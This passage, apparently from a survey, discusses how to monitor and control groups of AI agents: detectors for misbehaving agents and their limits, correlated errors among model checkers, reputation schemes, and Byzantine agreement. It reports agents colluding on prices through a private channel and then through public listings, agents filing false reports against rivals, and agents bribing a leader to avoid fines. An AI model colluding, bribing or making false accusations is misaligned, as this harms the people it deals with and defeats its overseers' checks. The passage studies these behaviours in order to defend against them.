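| F (tester) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | – |

The busiest link, from C to D, carries 14 of the 70 hand-offs. D is the bottleneck, because the writers' work reaches the merger or the tester only through D, which received 27 tasks and passed on nine. The other 18 may be waiting in D's queue, or D may have rejected them. The log of claims would show which.

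The table also contains a closed path, from D to E to F and back to D. The task numbers, unlike the counts, can show whether any one task went all the way round. Suppose they show that the same change has gone round four times. The tester returns it to the reviewer instead of to the agent that wrote it, and the reviewer finds nothing new and approves it again. Each of the three agents appears from its own log to be doing its job promptly, but the route is wrong. Sending failed changes back to B or C would fix it.

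### Information that only the group holds

Some patterns are harder to see than a loop. Suppose two agents each set a switch at random, and a machine starts a minute later if exactly one switch is on. Given only one agent's log, the chance of a start is still one half. Given both logs, you can tell whether the machine will start, so together they provide one bit of information that neither provides alone.

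Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested groups of agents for information of this kind. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react in the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they do better by settling into different roles.

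One of Riedl's measures is

S = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁)

V is the group's total error, Xₖ is agent k's guess minus an equal share of the target, and I is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. S is positive when the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each agent's guess gives separately. If all ten agents carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times, so S can miss close coordination. Riedl therefore added tests on pairs and triples of agents. To rule out chance, he also repeated the calculations on shuffled data. One version mixed up which agent made which guess, and another shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to each other.

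Across 600 groups, the result was far stronger than in the shuffled data. But only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant at the usual 5% level, fewer than chance would normally produce. The measure is therefore evidence about many groups taken together, and an operator could not use it as an alarm for a single group.

The guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error when the prompt gave the agents invented personalities and told them to think about what the others might do, but not when the prompt was plain or only gave them personalities. The share of groups that found the target was similar under all three prompts. Groups did better when their agents both shared a direction and contributed different information, but neither property predicted success by itself. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026)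 cites this work in arguing that researchers should test the common claim that a group is more than the sum of its parts, though the evidence so far comes from one simple game.

The set-up matters as much as the result for oversight, because these agents' guesses depended on one another through the shared feedback even though they sent each other no messages. A network of their messages would have had no links, and so would not have shown this dependence.

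### Matching prices in public

Agents can use the same kind of indirect link against the interests of the people they deal with. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where all of them bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anyone reading the channel would have caught them. When Anthropic then removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings.

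Reading messages could not reveal this, because there were none. Adding the listings board to the network as a node would help only a little, because it would show every seller reading the board and posting to it, which honest competitors also do.

Equal prices don't prove collusion, because competition can also produce them. If the wholesale price is 10, sellers who keep undercutting each other should all end up charging about 10. If they all charge 15, they are probably holding prices up. Anthropic describes the behaviour as collusion but does not report the matched price. An operator could check for collusion by running the same agents without access to the listings and comparing the prices.

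*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends monitoring outcomes such as prices, bids and resource use, as well as communication. The operator can then use statistical tests to look for suspiciously stable patterns. To do this, the operator has to record outcomes alongside interactions and have some idea of what the outcomes would be if the agents were acting independently.

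### Scoring agents automatically

Nobody can read a table with a thousand rows every hour. Several research groups have built software that looks for misbehaving agents in the network, usually in four steps:

1. Represent the group. Each agent becomes a point and each channel between agents a link. A language model converts what each agent wrote into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
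2. Learn what is normal. A graph neural network, a program that combines each agent's numbers with those of its neighbours, trains on records of earlier runs.
3. Score each agent by how far it departs from the normal pattern or how closely it resembles known attackers.
4. Cut the links of agents with high scores, so that the others no longer receive their messages.

G-Safeguard, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), learns from runs in which researchers have marked the attackers. XG-Guard, which Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, trains only on runs without attacks. It averages what all the agents wrote to find the theme of the discussion and scores each agent by its distance from that theme. It also highlights the words that raised an agent's score, though it sometimes highlights punctuation marks too.

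In *SAIGuard*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that the other methods act only after an agent has done something harmful, and that isolating an agent also removes its useful work. Before any agent receives a message, their software estimates how it would change the state of each agent and of the whole group. If the change is unlike anything in normal runs, the software blocks the message or has the sender rewrite it. In a trial with six agents, an attack through one agent's tools changed no single agent's state by more than 3%, but changed the group's combined state by 52%.

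Each detection score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen attacker above a randomly chosen normal agent, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| | G-Safeguard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Runs with marked attackers | Runs without attacks | Runs without attacks |
| Attacks tested by its developers | Planted instructions, misused tools, false memories | The same three | The same three and altered messages |
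| Response | Cuts the agent's outgoing links | Cuts all links of the three highest-scoring agents | Blocks or replaces the message |
| Detection score, tests by Pan and colleagues | 95–100% | 87–99.6% | Not tested |
| Attack success, tests by Shi and colleagues (35% with no defence) | 17% | 17% | 5% |
| Task accuracy, same tests (64% with no defence) | 80% | 80% | 90% |

In G-Safeguard's own tests, groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents connected through a central agent answered common-sense questions over three rounds. Without G-Safeguard, the share giving wrong or malicious answers rose from 25% to 74%. When G-Safeguard cut links between agents, the share ended at 29%. G-Safeguard was trained on groups of eight, but it also worked in a group of 80, where it cut the share from 23% to 2%. It failed against tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which did more damage with G-Safeguard than without it in all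 four network layouts.

SAIGuard's lead over XG-Guard is less secure than it looks in the table. About four fifths of it comes from attacks with false memories, which succeeded 3% of the time against SAIGuard and 39% against XG-Guard. Pan and colleagues used false memories from the same source, but their attacks succeeded only about 4% of the time against XG-Guard. The two teams must have set up or measured the attack differently, so we would need an independent test to know which method handles it better.

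XG-Guard also relies on most agents behaving well. If they all share an error, none of them stands out. Most of the established agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a detector that looks for departures from the group's theme might well have flagged those that stayed out. Comparing the group with earlier runs avoids this problem, but requires someone to know that those runs were normal.

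### Results on new cases

All these tests used deliberate attacks of a few familiar types. *MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detection methods on mistakes that agents made without being attacked. Groups of agents solved escape-room puzzles by choosing a puzzle, finding a clue, doing a calculation and adjusting an instrument. The software that generated the puzzles also generated the answers, so it could label every step as right or wrong without a human judge. The test set for detectors drew on 17,180 steps, about a fifth of them wrong.

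G-Safeguard scored 83% when it trained on fully labelled data and 80% when it had labels for only 5% of the errors. Both scores are clearly better than guessing but well below the 95–100% it scored on attacks. XGBoost and random forest, two general-purpose methods that don't use the network, did slightly better, at 88% and 86%. BlindGuard, a forerunner of XG-Guard that also trains only on normal runs, scored 42%, which is worse than guessing. It had scored between 56% and 94% in the attack tests by Pan and colleagues.

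High scores on attacks therefore don't carry over to ordinary errors. Even the 83% may overstate how well a detector would do on a new system, because Ma and colleagues retrained every detector on their own data and split individual steps at random between training and testing, so a detector could be trained and tested on steps from the same run. The benchmark did not include XG-Guard or SAIGuard. BlindGuard's result is a reason to be cautious about methods that learn only from normal runs, although another such method, DOMINANT, reached 70%.

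The puzzles also show that an operator who checks only final results would miss some errors. Depending on the model, 8% to 30% of the wrong steps occurred in puzzles that the group still solved.

### How many alerts are right

Suppose 1,000 agents are at work and five are misbehaving. A detector catches 90% of misbehaving agents and wrongly flags 2% of the others. On average it raises

0.90 × 5 = 4.5 correct alerts, and
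0.02 × 995 = 19.9 false ones.

Only about 18% of the alerts (4.5 of 24.4) are right, so a person who checks five of them should expect to find about one misbehaving agent. If the software rescores every agent each hour and its errors vary from hour to hour, it will raise nearly 480 false alerts a day.

The same detector would look excellent in the laboratory tests of Shi and colleagues, where three of the eight agents in each group were attackers. It would raise an average of 2.7 correct alerts and 0.1 false ones per group, so 96% of its alerts would be correct. XG-Guard always flags three agents, which also suits such a test, but in a group with no attackers it would isolate three innocent agents.

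Lowering the false alarm rate helps more than catching the last few abnormal agents. For half the alerts to be right in the group of 1,000, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 0.45% of normal agents. Zhang and colleagues report that Skynet, which scores whole jobs instead of agents, raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal jobs. If five jobs in 1,000 were abnormal, and Skynet caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged exactly 1% of normal jobs, about 31% of its alerts would be right.

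Another remedy is to check the flagged agents a second time. If an independent detector with the same error rates examined the 24.4 flagged agents, it would confirm about four misbehaving agents and 0.4 normal ones, so 91% of the confirmed alerts would be right. However, the two checks together would miss about one misbehaving agent in five, compared with one in ten for a single check. The second check also has to make different mistakes from the first. G-Safeguard and XG-Guard use the same kind of model to convert text into numbers, so they may well be wrong about the same agents. Reports from other agents, outcome data or a person reading the log would be more independent.

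Cutting links after the first alert would isolate about twenty working agents to stop four or five. In a group like this, an alert is better used to decide whose records to read first.

### Tracing a failure to its source

Even when an alert correctly flags a faulty agent, the error may have started with another agent. In puzzles where several steps went wrong, G-Safeguard detected 17% of the first errors, 64% of those in the middle and 68% of the last. It was much better at detecting agents that had built on a mistake than the agent that had made it.

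Failure attribution works backwards from the result, and the answer depends on how one defines the cause. *DCFA* (2026) defines it as the earliest mistake whose correction could have turned the failure into a success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, as noted earlier, defines it as the step after which success was no longer possible. Suppose B writes a wrong conversion rate for the shop, D approves it, E merges it, and F passes it because its tests cover only euros. Customers then pay the wrong amount. Correcting B's rate would have prevented this, so B's mistake is the cause under the first definition. But F could still have caught the error, so F's step is the cause under the second. The company needs both answers, because it should correct the rate and extend the tests.

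Researchers need labelled examples to measure attribution methods, and labelling takes a lot of work. Who&When, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, contains 184 runs. According to Ma and colleagues, three experts spent 84 hours labelling them, or about 27 minutes per run. Ma and colleagues also describe later work that found a failure often has several plausible explanations, so even careful experts may not produce a single right answer.

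Newer methods try to avoid having a language model read the whole log and identify what caused a failure. *DCFA* argues that this produces shallow answers and works less well on long logs. It builds a network of dependencies between steps, then examines the chains that lead to the failure. *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (2026) replaces the language model with a small graph neural network, and notes that even the most powerful models have limited accuracy at this task. *ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents in one run, each with its own faulty steps and types of error. That suits decentralised groups better, but the method still treats the run as a single numbered sequence of steps.

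Until these methods are more accurate, an operator should treat the agent they identify as a lead for a reviewer to check. Reid and colleagues propose testing the reviewers too. Reviewers would occasionally receive a finished job and have to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where they could have intervened. If they can't do this for a job that went well, the records probably lack the detail needed to explain one that fails.

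### When no one sees the whole network

Reconstruction is harder when the records belong to different organisations. Suppose the shop owns the first four agents in the table, a contractor owns the merger (E) and a testing firm owns the tester (F). The shop sees the links from D to E and from F to D, the contractor sees those from D to E and from E to F, and the testing firm sees those from E to F and from F to D. None of them can see the full loop in its own logs. But if the task number stays the same across all three organisations, the shop can recognise a change it has already approved.

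Skynet collects such evidence through the chain of delegation. Each agent that takes on a subtask records its own part and returns the record when it finishes, and the planner at the top combines them. This suits a job with one planner at its head, but a group without one would have to choose a member to hold the combined record. A task stuck in a loop never finishes, so its records might never come back. For work outside the organisation, Zhang and colleagues assume that remote attestation is available, meaning technical proof that a record comes from the expected software and that nobody has altered it. They leave building such a system to others.

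*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes independent bodies with the authority to monitor markets of agents, investigate incidents and intervene. They would watch for sudden jumps in what a collective can do, especially if it is also gathering resources and coordinating more closely. They would also search the interaction network for clusters of agents that may be forming an "intelligence core". Nobody seems to have shown that such a core would look different from an ordinary busy team.

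Gordon's findings about how contact rates regulate ant colonies suggest another way to monitor a network, but no published proposal seems to apply them to the oversight of AI agents. A proposal would have to specify what counts as a contact between agents, how the normal rate changes with the amount of work, and how large a departure from that rate should prompt a check. Researchers could first test whether contact rates distinguish the logs of past incidents from those of ordinary busy days.

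## Having agents check one another

A detector that scores an interaction network monitors the agents from outside. Agents can also check one another, as they did when reviewing each other's findings in Anthropic's bug search. A peer already working on a task often understands it better than a general monitor would, and a group can add checkers as it grows. But a checker must notice a mistake, be willing to act on it, and have the power to stop it.

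### Who could have prevented the harm

In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) precisely define the power to stop a mistake. They consider sequences of decisions, some of which end in harm. An agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point in the sequence, it had a strategy that would have avoided all harm whatever the others did. A design has peer k-oversight if every sequence that ends in harm has at least k responsible agents.

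In the main example, six factories discharge waste in order, from 1 to 6, into three lakes. Factories 1 and 4 can use lake A or B, factories 2 and 5 can use B or C, and factories 3 and 6 can use A or C. Each lake therefore has four factories on its shore, and its fish die only if all four use it.

If one AI agent controls every factory, only that agent can be responsible. Suppose instead that Red controls factories 1 and 4, Amber controls 2 and 5, and Green controls 3 and 6. If factories 1 and 3 both use lake A, its fish will die only if factories 4 and 6 use it too. Red controls factory 4 and Green controls factory 6, so either agent can save the fish on its own. The other lakes work the same way, so the design has 2-oversight.

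Two agents can also achieve this. If Pink controls the first three factories and Purple the last three, each can guarantee safety from the start by sending one load to each lake, because the other can add at most two loads to any lake.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever k-oversight is possible, k agents are enough to provide it. They also give an algorithm that finds a suitable division of control or shows that none exists. It works backwards from the harmful endings and assigns a number to every decision point. The number is 0 where harm has become unavoidable, and it rises with the number of wrong choices that still separate the group from that point. No choice lowers the number by more than one, and every decision point offers a choice that does not lower it. A group that starts at k must therefore pass through every number from k down to 1 before it causes harm. If a different agent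 makes the decisions at each number, each of the k agents could have kept the number from falling.

The starting number for the six factories is 3, so 3-oversight is possible. Pink controls the first three factories. If two of them use the same lake, Purple controls the next factory on that lake's shore, and Green controls the one after that. Any of the three agents could then have saved the fish.

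The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the decision graph, but that graph can be enormous. Six factories with two options each have 64 possible endings, and thirty such factories have more than a billion.

The definition also assumes that agents act one at a time, know every earlier decision and have a complete list of harmful outcomes. Agents in a decentralised group often act at the same time. Mohsen and Naumov give a smaller example in which three factories choose simultaneously. They show that no factory can guarantee the fish's survival, so none is responsible.

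Even when these conditions hold, an agent that can prevent harm may not recognise it or may be unwilling to act. In the earlier example of the online shop's wrong conversion rate, four agents could each have stopped the change, but none recognised the error. Mohsen and Naumov suggest that (k + 1)-oversight defends against k agents that collude. That defence works only if the remaining agent sees the danger and does not share the others' mistaken belief.

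### Why copies make weak checkers

Suppose three checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so 8 faults in 1,000 get through. If the checkers are copies that all miss the same faults, 200 in 1,000 get through.

Most checkers are somewhere in between. For two of them, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula

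share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the checkers' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 20%, together they miss 4% at a correlation of 0, 8% at 0.25, 12% at 0.5 and 20% at 1. Improving both checkers so that each misses only 15% would reduce the 12% to 8.6%, almost as much as halving the correlation would.

A common remedy is to pair models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by having 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether statements were true. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing across families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5%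 to 29%, so an operator would learn more from measuring a particular pair than from knowing who made the models.

Adding more judges also helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that would carry the same information is then

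9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

and no panel with that average correlation can exceed 2.6, however large it is. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, though fewer than one such case would be expected if they had erred independently. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On another set of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points.

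The models in Kohli's study date from 2024 and 2025, and the study treated the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct. Those people disagreed on many of the questions, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible. But other studies also find strong correlations between models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. As models improve, each may therefore miss fewer faults but be less useful as a check on the others.

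Ant colonies seem to avoid this weakness. In the World Economic Forum's *Two lessons from ant colony organization*, Gordon suggests that each ant has its own boundary between the smell of nestmates and that of strangers, which shifts depending on the ants it has met. An intruder that deceives one ant may therefore fail to deceive the next. If each ant had an independent 20% chance of recognising the intruder, the chance that at least one of twenty ants would recognise it would be 98.8%, compared with 20% if all twenty had identical boundaries.

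The colony also benefits because a single ant can react without waiting for a majority. Software agents could follow the same rule, but their false alarms would add up. If each of twenty independent checkers wrongly objected to 2% of good changes, together they would block about a third of all good changes.

An operator can plant known faults to measure how many the checkers all miss. Suppose each of three checkers misses 20 of 100 planted faults, and all three miss the same 15. The second and third checkers then raise the number of faults caught only from 80 to 85. A checker that works differently, such as an ordinary test program or an agent that tries out the finished shop without reading its code, might catch some of the remaining 15.

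Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to detect errors shared by two models without knowing the correct answers. They ask both models about a statement and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. Up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted in their text answers were false, and this method could establish that at least 11% were. It misses cases where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. Training a checker to be consistent can therefore hide its errors from this test without removing them.

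### Whom to believe

A checker often has to rely on what other agents report. Anthropic tested whether Claude models would notice an unreliable source. A listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so the lying scout would eventually contradict an honest one, but nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for the Sonnet models.

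In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, for example when buying property or hiring. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, while the decisive facts for the better one were each known to only one agent. The better option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models. Voting by coin toss would have given it a majority 31% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it. The groups failed because members didn't share what they alone knew, or because the others gave it too little weight.

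Making agents more suspicious would help with the lying scout but make the groups perform worse. If agents ignore any report that nobody else confirms, they will reject most of the scout's lies but also the decisive fact, since only one agent has it. If they become more trusting, they will give the decisive fact more weight but also believe more of the lies.

An agent can judge a peer's report better by asking who was in a position to know. Suppose several agents are reviewing a change to an online shop, and one reports that the shop miscalculates refunds in yen. If two others tested the same refunds and found no error, their results count against the report. If nobody else tested refunds in yen, the others' approval of the change is no evidence either way, and someone should run the test. Agents may already do some of this. In *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026), agents sharing a message board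 usually verified their peers' claims before acting on them.

### False reports and reputation

Checking every report takes work, so a group might give more weight to agents that have been reliable before. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this idea in simulations of social-media marketing, competing chatbots and a shared fishery. Agents could report rivals for breaking rules, and half the agents in each group were "bad". Some ran models trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations, and others were prompted to win at all costs.

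Under the simplest rule, any report removed the accused agent. The bad agents filed false reports against their competitors, and those with the unrelated training did so without being told to abuse the system. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the rule removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same models reported mostly real offenders, probably because another agent's overfishing reduced their own catch.

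Ye and Steinhardt then had a small language model check reports before anyone was removed, and gave each reporter a reputation:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Here v is the number of reports that the checker upheld and f the number it rejected. Every agent starts at 2/3, and the system ignores accusations until the combined reputation of the agents making them is high enough. However, an agent that files two valid reports for every false one keeps its reputation of 2/3 indefinitely. An escalating version replaces f with a multiple of 1 + 2 + … + f, so each false report counts more than the last. If the multiplier is 3, an agent with four valid reports and two false ones drops to 0.38, and one with forty valid and twenty false drops to 0.06.

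The table gives results for the agents with unrelated training. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores mean it removed more offenders for each innocent agent it removed.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
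| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Escalating reputation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing agents that make false reports deters abuse, but it also punishes honest mistakes and the checker's own errors. Removal gave the best results against some of the most abusive agents, but also the worst single result in the study. Escalating reputation came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent, so it is the safer choice when an operator doesn't know what kind of misconduct to expect.

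Relying on reputation can still cause the group to miss a serious fault, because the only agent to see it may have a poor record. An operator could reduce this risk by checking a small random sample of the reports that the system would otherwise ignore.

### Publishing what everyone did

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) tested whether agents cooperate more when all of them can see who cheated and how they were punished. The study ran 4,320 games with groups of five agents. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received ten points and decided how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to every member, so contributing raised the group's total but lowered the contributor's own. One agent led the group and could fine the others, and the fined points were destroyed. In two-thirds of the games, members could also offer the leader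 payments.

In half of the games, agents saw a record of past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's decisions on those offers, and fines. The table shows how this record changed the group's total earnings in games that allowed payments. In some of these games, the researchers planted a free rider that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

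| Model | What the leader was told to maximise | No planted free rider | Planted free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Its own earnings | −7.3%* | −15.2%* |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Its own and the group's | −1.5% | −12.4%* |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | The group's first | −2.0% | −3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Its own earnings | +3.7% | −4.5%* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Its own and the group's | +0.8% | −6.1%* |
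| Claude Haiku 5.5 | The group's first | +9.1%* | −8.6%* |

The two models' groups seem to have lost earnings for different reasons. Luna leaders were more lenient with members that paid them. Without a public record, leaders maximising their own earnings fined members that contributed nothing an average of 7.7 points if they offered no payment and 1.8 if they did. If each point in the pool returns 0.5 to every member, a member that contributes all ten points loses a net 5 points by doing so. At those average fines, a member that contributes nothing loses 7.7 points without a payment but only 3.8 with a payment of two points, so bribery makes cheating worthwhile.

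In Luna groups with a planted free rider, making the public record visible to every member raised the other members' offers to the leader by a factor of 9 to 16, though from a very low level. Members also roughly halved their contributions under two of the three kinds of leader.

Haiku members almost never offered payments, and their leaders often fined those that did. But when there was a planted free rider and a public record, the members contributed 17% less under one kind of leader and 38% less under another. Baltaji and Varshney suggest that seeing another agent contribute nothing, even when the leader punished that agent, discouraged them.

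The study doesn't show that publishing punishments alone is harmful, because the record always showed them alongside other actions. In games without payments, the record contained only contributions and fines. Average group earnings in those games were 1% to 7% higher with the record in four of six comparisons and 1% to 2% lower in the other two. The larger losses occurred when the record also showed a persistent cheat trying to pay to avoid punishment. Each group was small, had a fixed leader and ran a single model, so other groups may respond differently.

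A visible record can also help agents resist cheating. As Baltaji and Varshney summarise it, a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues found that open channels in groups of research agents let cheating spread, but also let other agents detect fraud, organise resistance and enforce norms. Agents that resist cheating need a way to reach someone outside the group. The agents that objected during the July 2026 incident did not use one. An operator could send the full record to a separate auditor and show members only what they need. Baltaji and Varshney recommend testing this kind of selective disclosure.

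### Agreement when some members are faulty

Agents that vote or share a record need to receive the same information. A faulty agent may tell one peer that a change passed its tests and tell another that it failed. Computer scientists call such faults Byzantine, after the paper *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In it, Lamport, Shostak and Pease looked for a procedure by which all reliable members would follow the same order, and would follow the sender's actual order if the sender was reliable.

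Three agents cannot reliably agree on an order using unsigned messages if one of them may be faulty. Suppose A sends B the order "merge", and C tells B that A's order was "hold". Either C is misreporting A's order or A sent different orders to B and C, and B can't tell which.

With four members, the three recipients can tell each other what they received and take the majority. If A is reliable and D is faulty, B and C each have two copies of A's order and at most one false version. If A is faulty and sends three different orders, the three recipients exchange them, see the same set and apply the same rule. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, so sixteen agents can tolerate five.

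If members can sign messages with signatures that nobody can forge, this limit disappears, because C can't invent an order from A. Also, if A signs two contradictory orders, B and C can compare them and know that A is faulty.

For sixteen agents and five faults, the original procedure for unsigned messages may involve about 3.6 million messages, though members can combine some of them. Lamport and colleagues also stress that agreement guarantees only that every reliable member uses the same input, even if that input is meaningless. The limit on f counts every agent that fails, whatever the cause. If twelve of sixteen copies of a model share a false belief, all twelve are faulty, and the group can agree on the wrong answer.

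Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, added a financial penalty for unreliable information. Their robots drove across a floor of black and white tiles and estimated the share of white ones, which was 25%. The procedure had four parts:

1. Every robot received some tokens at the start and further payments at longer and longer intervals.
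2. A robot spent tokens to submit an estimate.
3. A program on a shared blockchain rejected estimates that were too far out of line and rewarded the robots whose estimates it accepted.
4. Robots that kept submitting rejected estimates ran out of tokens and lost their influence on the result.

With 24 robots, nine of which always reported 0%, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. A plain average of accurate and false reports would have been about 9 points too low. This result doesn't contradict the 3f + 1 limit, even though more than a third of the robots were faulty, because the robots signed their messages and the faulty ones sent everyone the same false number.

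The method was slower with more faulty robots, and it was sometimes unfair. In one run, two honest robots submitted poor estimates before they had taken many readings, and earned much less than the others from then on. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter faulty robots could get round their fairly simple rules.

If enough robots share an error, the token economy could penalise the robots that are right. Suppose 15 of the 24 robots have the same sensor fault and report that 0% of the tiles are white, while nine correctly report 25%. A plain average would give about 9%. A rule that rejects unusual estimates would probably treat the nine correct reports as outliers, push the group's answer towards 0% and leave the accurate robots without tokens. The operator could detect the fault by having every robot measure a patch of floor where the share of white tiles is known.

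## Steering and stopping a group through its environment

If 15 of 24 robots share a faulty sensor, repairing one of them barely helps, because the other 14 still report 0%. Many corrections to software agents have the same weakness. An overseer can tell one agent to stop using an outdated price format, but the next agent may copy it again from files still in the repository. Correcting the files affects every agent that reads them. In this stigmergic approach to oversight, the overseer changes what the agents share and lets them respond to it.

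### Why commands to single agents can fail

A person can pay attention to only a limited number of robots at once. *Swarm Metaverse for Multi-Level Autonomy Using Digital Twins* cites simulated rescue missions in which performance improved when the number of robots rose from four to eight, but fell when it rose to twelve. Robots in a swarm also respond to each other, so a robot's neighbours can cancel out the effect of an order given to it.

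In *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, Brown, Goodrich and colleagues (2016) studied this effect in simulated agents that avoid close neighbours, face the same way as others nearby and move towards the rest. Under the same rules, the group can settle into a flock that travels in one direction or a ring that circles on the spot. Both patterns are stable, so the group tends to return to its pattern after a small disturbance. A simulated operator sent a constant command to between 10 and 100 agents for 200 seconds, then stopped. To change the pattern, the command had to reach enough agents and influence them strongly enough relative to their neighbours. Brown and colleagues conclude that an operator who reaches only one agent may need to persist for a long time, and may never change the group.

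A change could also be temporary. When the operator drew some agents in a ring towards a distant point, the group became a stretched-out flock, but it usually returned to a ring once the command stopped. Telling the same agents which way to face produced a lasting flock. In other trials, the command kept the ring from forming until the operator stopped. An overseer who checks too early can therefore mistake a temporary change for a lasting one, or give a new order just before the last one takes effect.

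Brown and colleagues also asked 33 people to keep up to four flocks on course. When they could control 70 agents in each flock and see 20, they kept an average of 2.9 flocks on course. When they could control 40 and see two, the average fell to 1.5. These numbers don't transfer to language-model agents, because those agents can understand and remember instructions. But they too may follow what their peers have left in a shared file instead of an order that only one of them received.

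### What an overseer can change

Paredes García writes an agent's next action as

action of agent i = Rᵢ(Oᵢ(m))

where m is the state of the medium, Oᵢ is the part of it that agent i sees, and Rᵢ is the agent's way of responding. An overseer can leave R alone and still change four things: the state, the view, the actions that the medium permits, and the rule by which traces decay. For an online shop, that could mean cancelling a task, hiding other agents' notes, requiring a review before a merge, or deleting notes after an hour. The formula assumes that an agent responds only to what it sees now. A language-model agent also remembers what it read earlier in its session, so a correction may not affect it until it reads the record again.

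Choosing the right change is harder. Boldini, Civitella and Porfiri (2024), in *Stigmergy: from mathematical modelling to control*, start from the pattern they want and calculate the traces that would produce it. They treat a large swarm as a fluid and assume that its units respond to traces exactly as they respond to each other. The designer first works out what push each part of the swarm needs, then which traces would supply it. In the simplest case, the units repel each other on a ring and the desired pattern stays still. The answer is then

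density of traces = B − desired density of units

where B is any constant large enough to avoid negative values. Suppose the designer wants 40, 30, 20 and 10 units in four equal sectors. With B equivalent to 40 per sector, the sectors get 0, 10, 20 and 30 traces. Each then contains 40 objects, so the pushes from either side roughly cancel and the units stay where they are.

No unit receives a command, though someone has to calculate the whole pattern centrally. Adding the same number of traces everywhere has no effect, which helps a designer who can add traces but not remove them. In the fluid simulation, the error at the peak of the pattern fell by more than 90% within 10 time units, while the sparse areas took about 50. The method also worked with 5,000 separate simulated units. Boldini and colleagues acknowledge that it does not suit every task, particularly with small teams, and that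 they have not tested it against disturbances. The method also requires an equation for how the units move. Nobody seems to have one for language-model agents, so an overseer has to use trial and error.

In *Ant swarm functional control via stigmergic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Pitteri, Guizzo and colleagues (2026) added 30 agents trained by reinforcement learning to a group of 300 simulated ants. The agents could influence the ants only by leaving pheromone. The researchers tested 42 combinations of how well the ants sensed pheromone and how randomly they moved. The ants and their pheromone formed clear structures in 13 combinations without the trained agents and in 28 with them.

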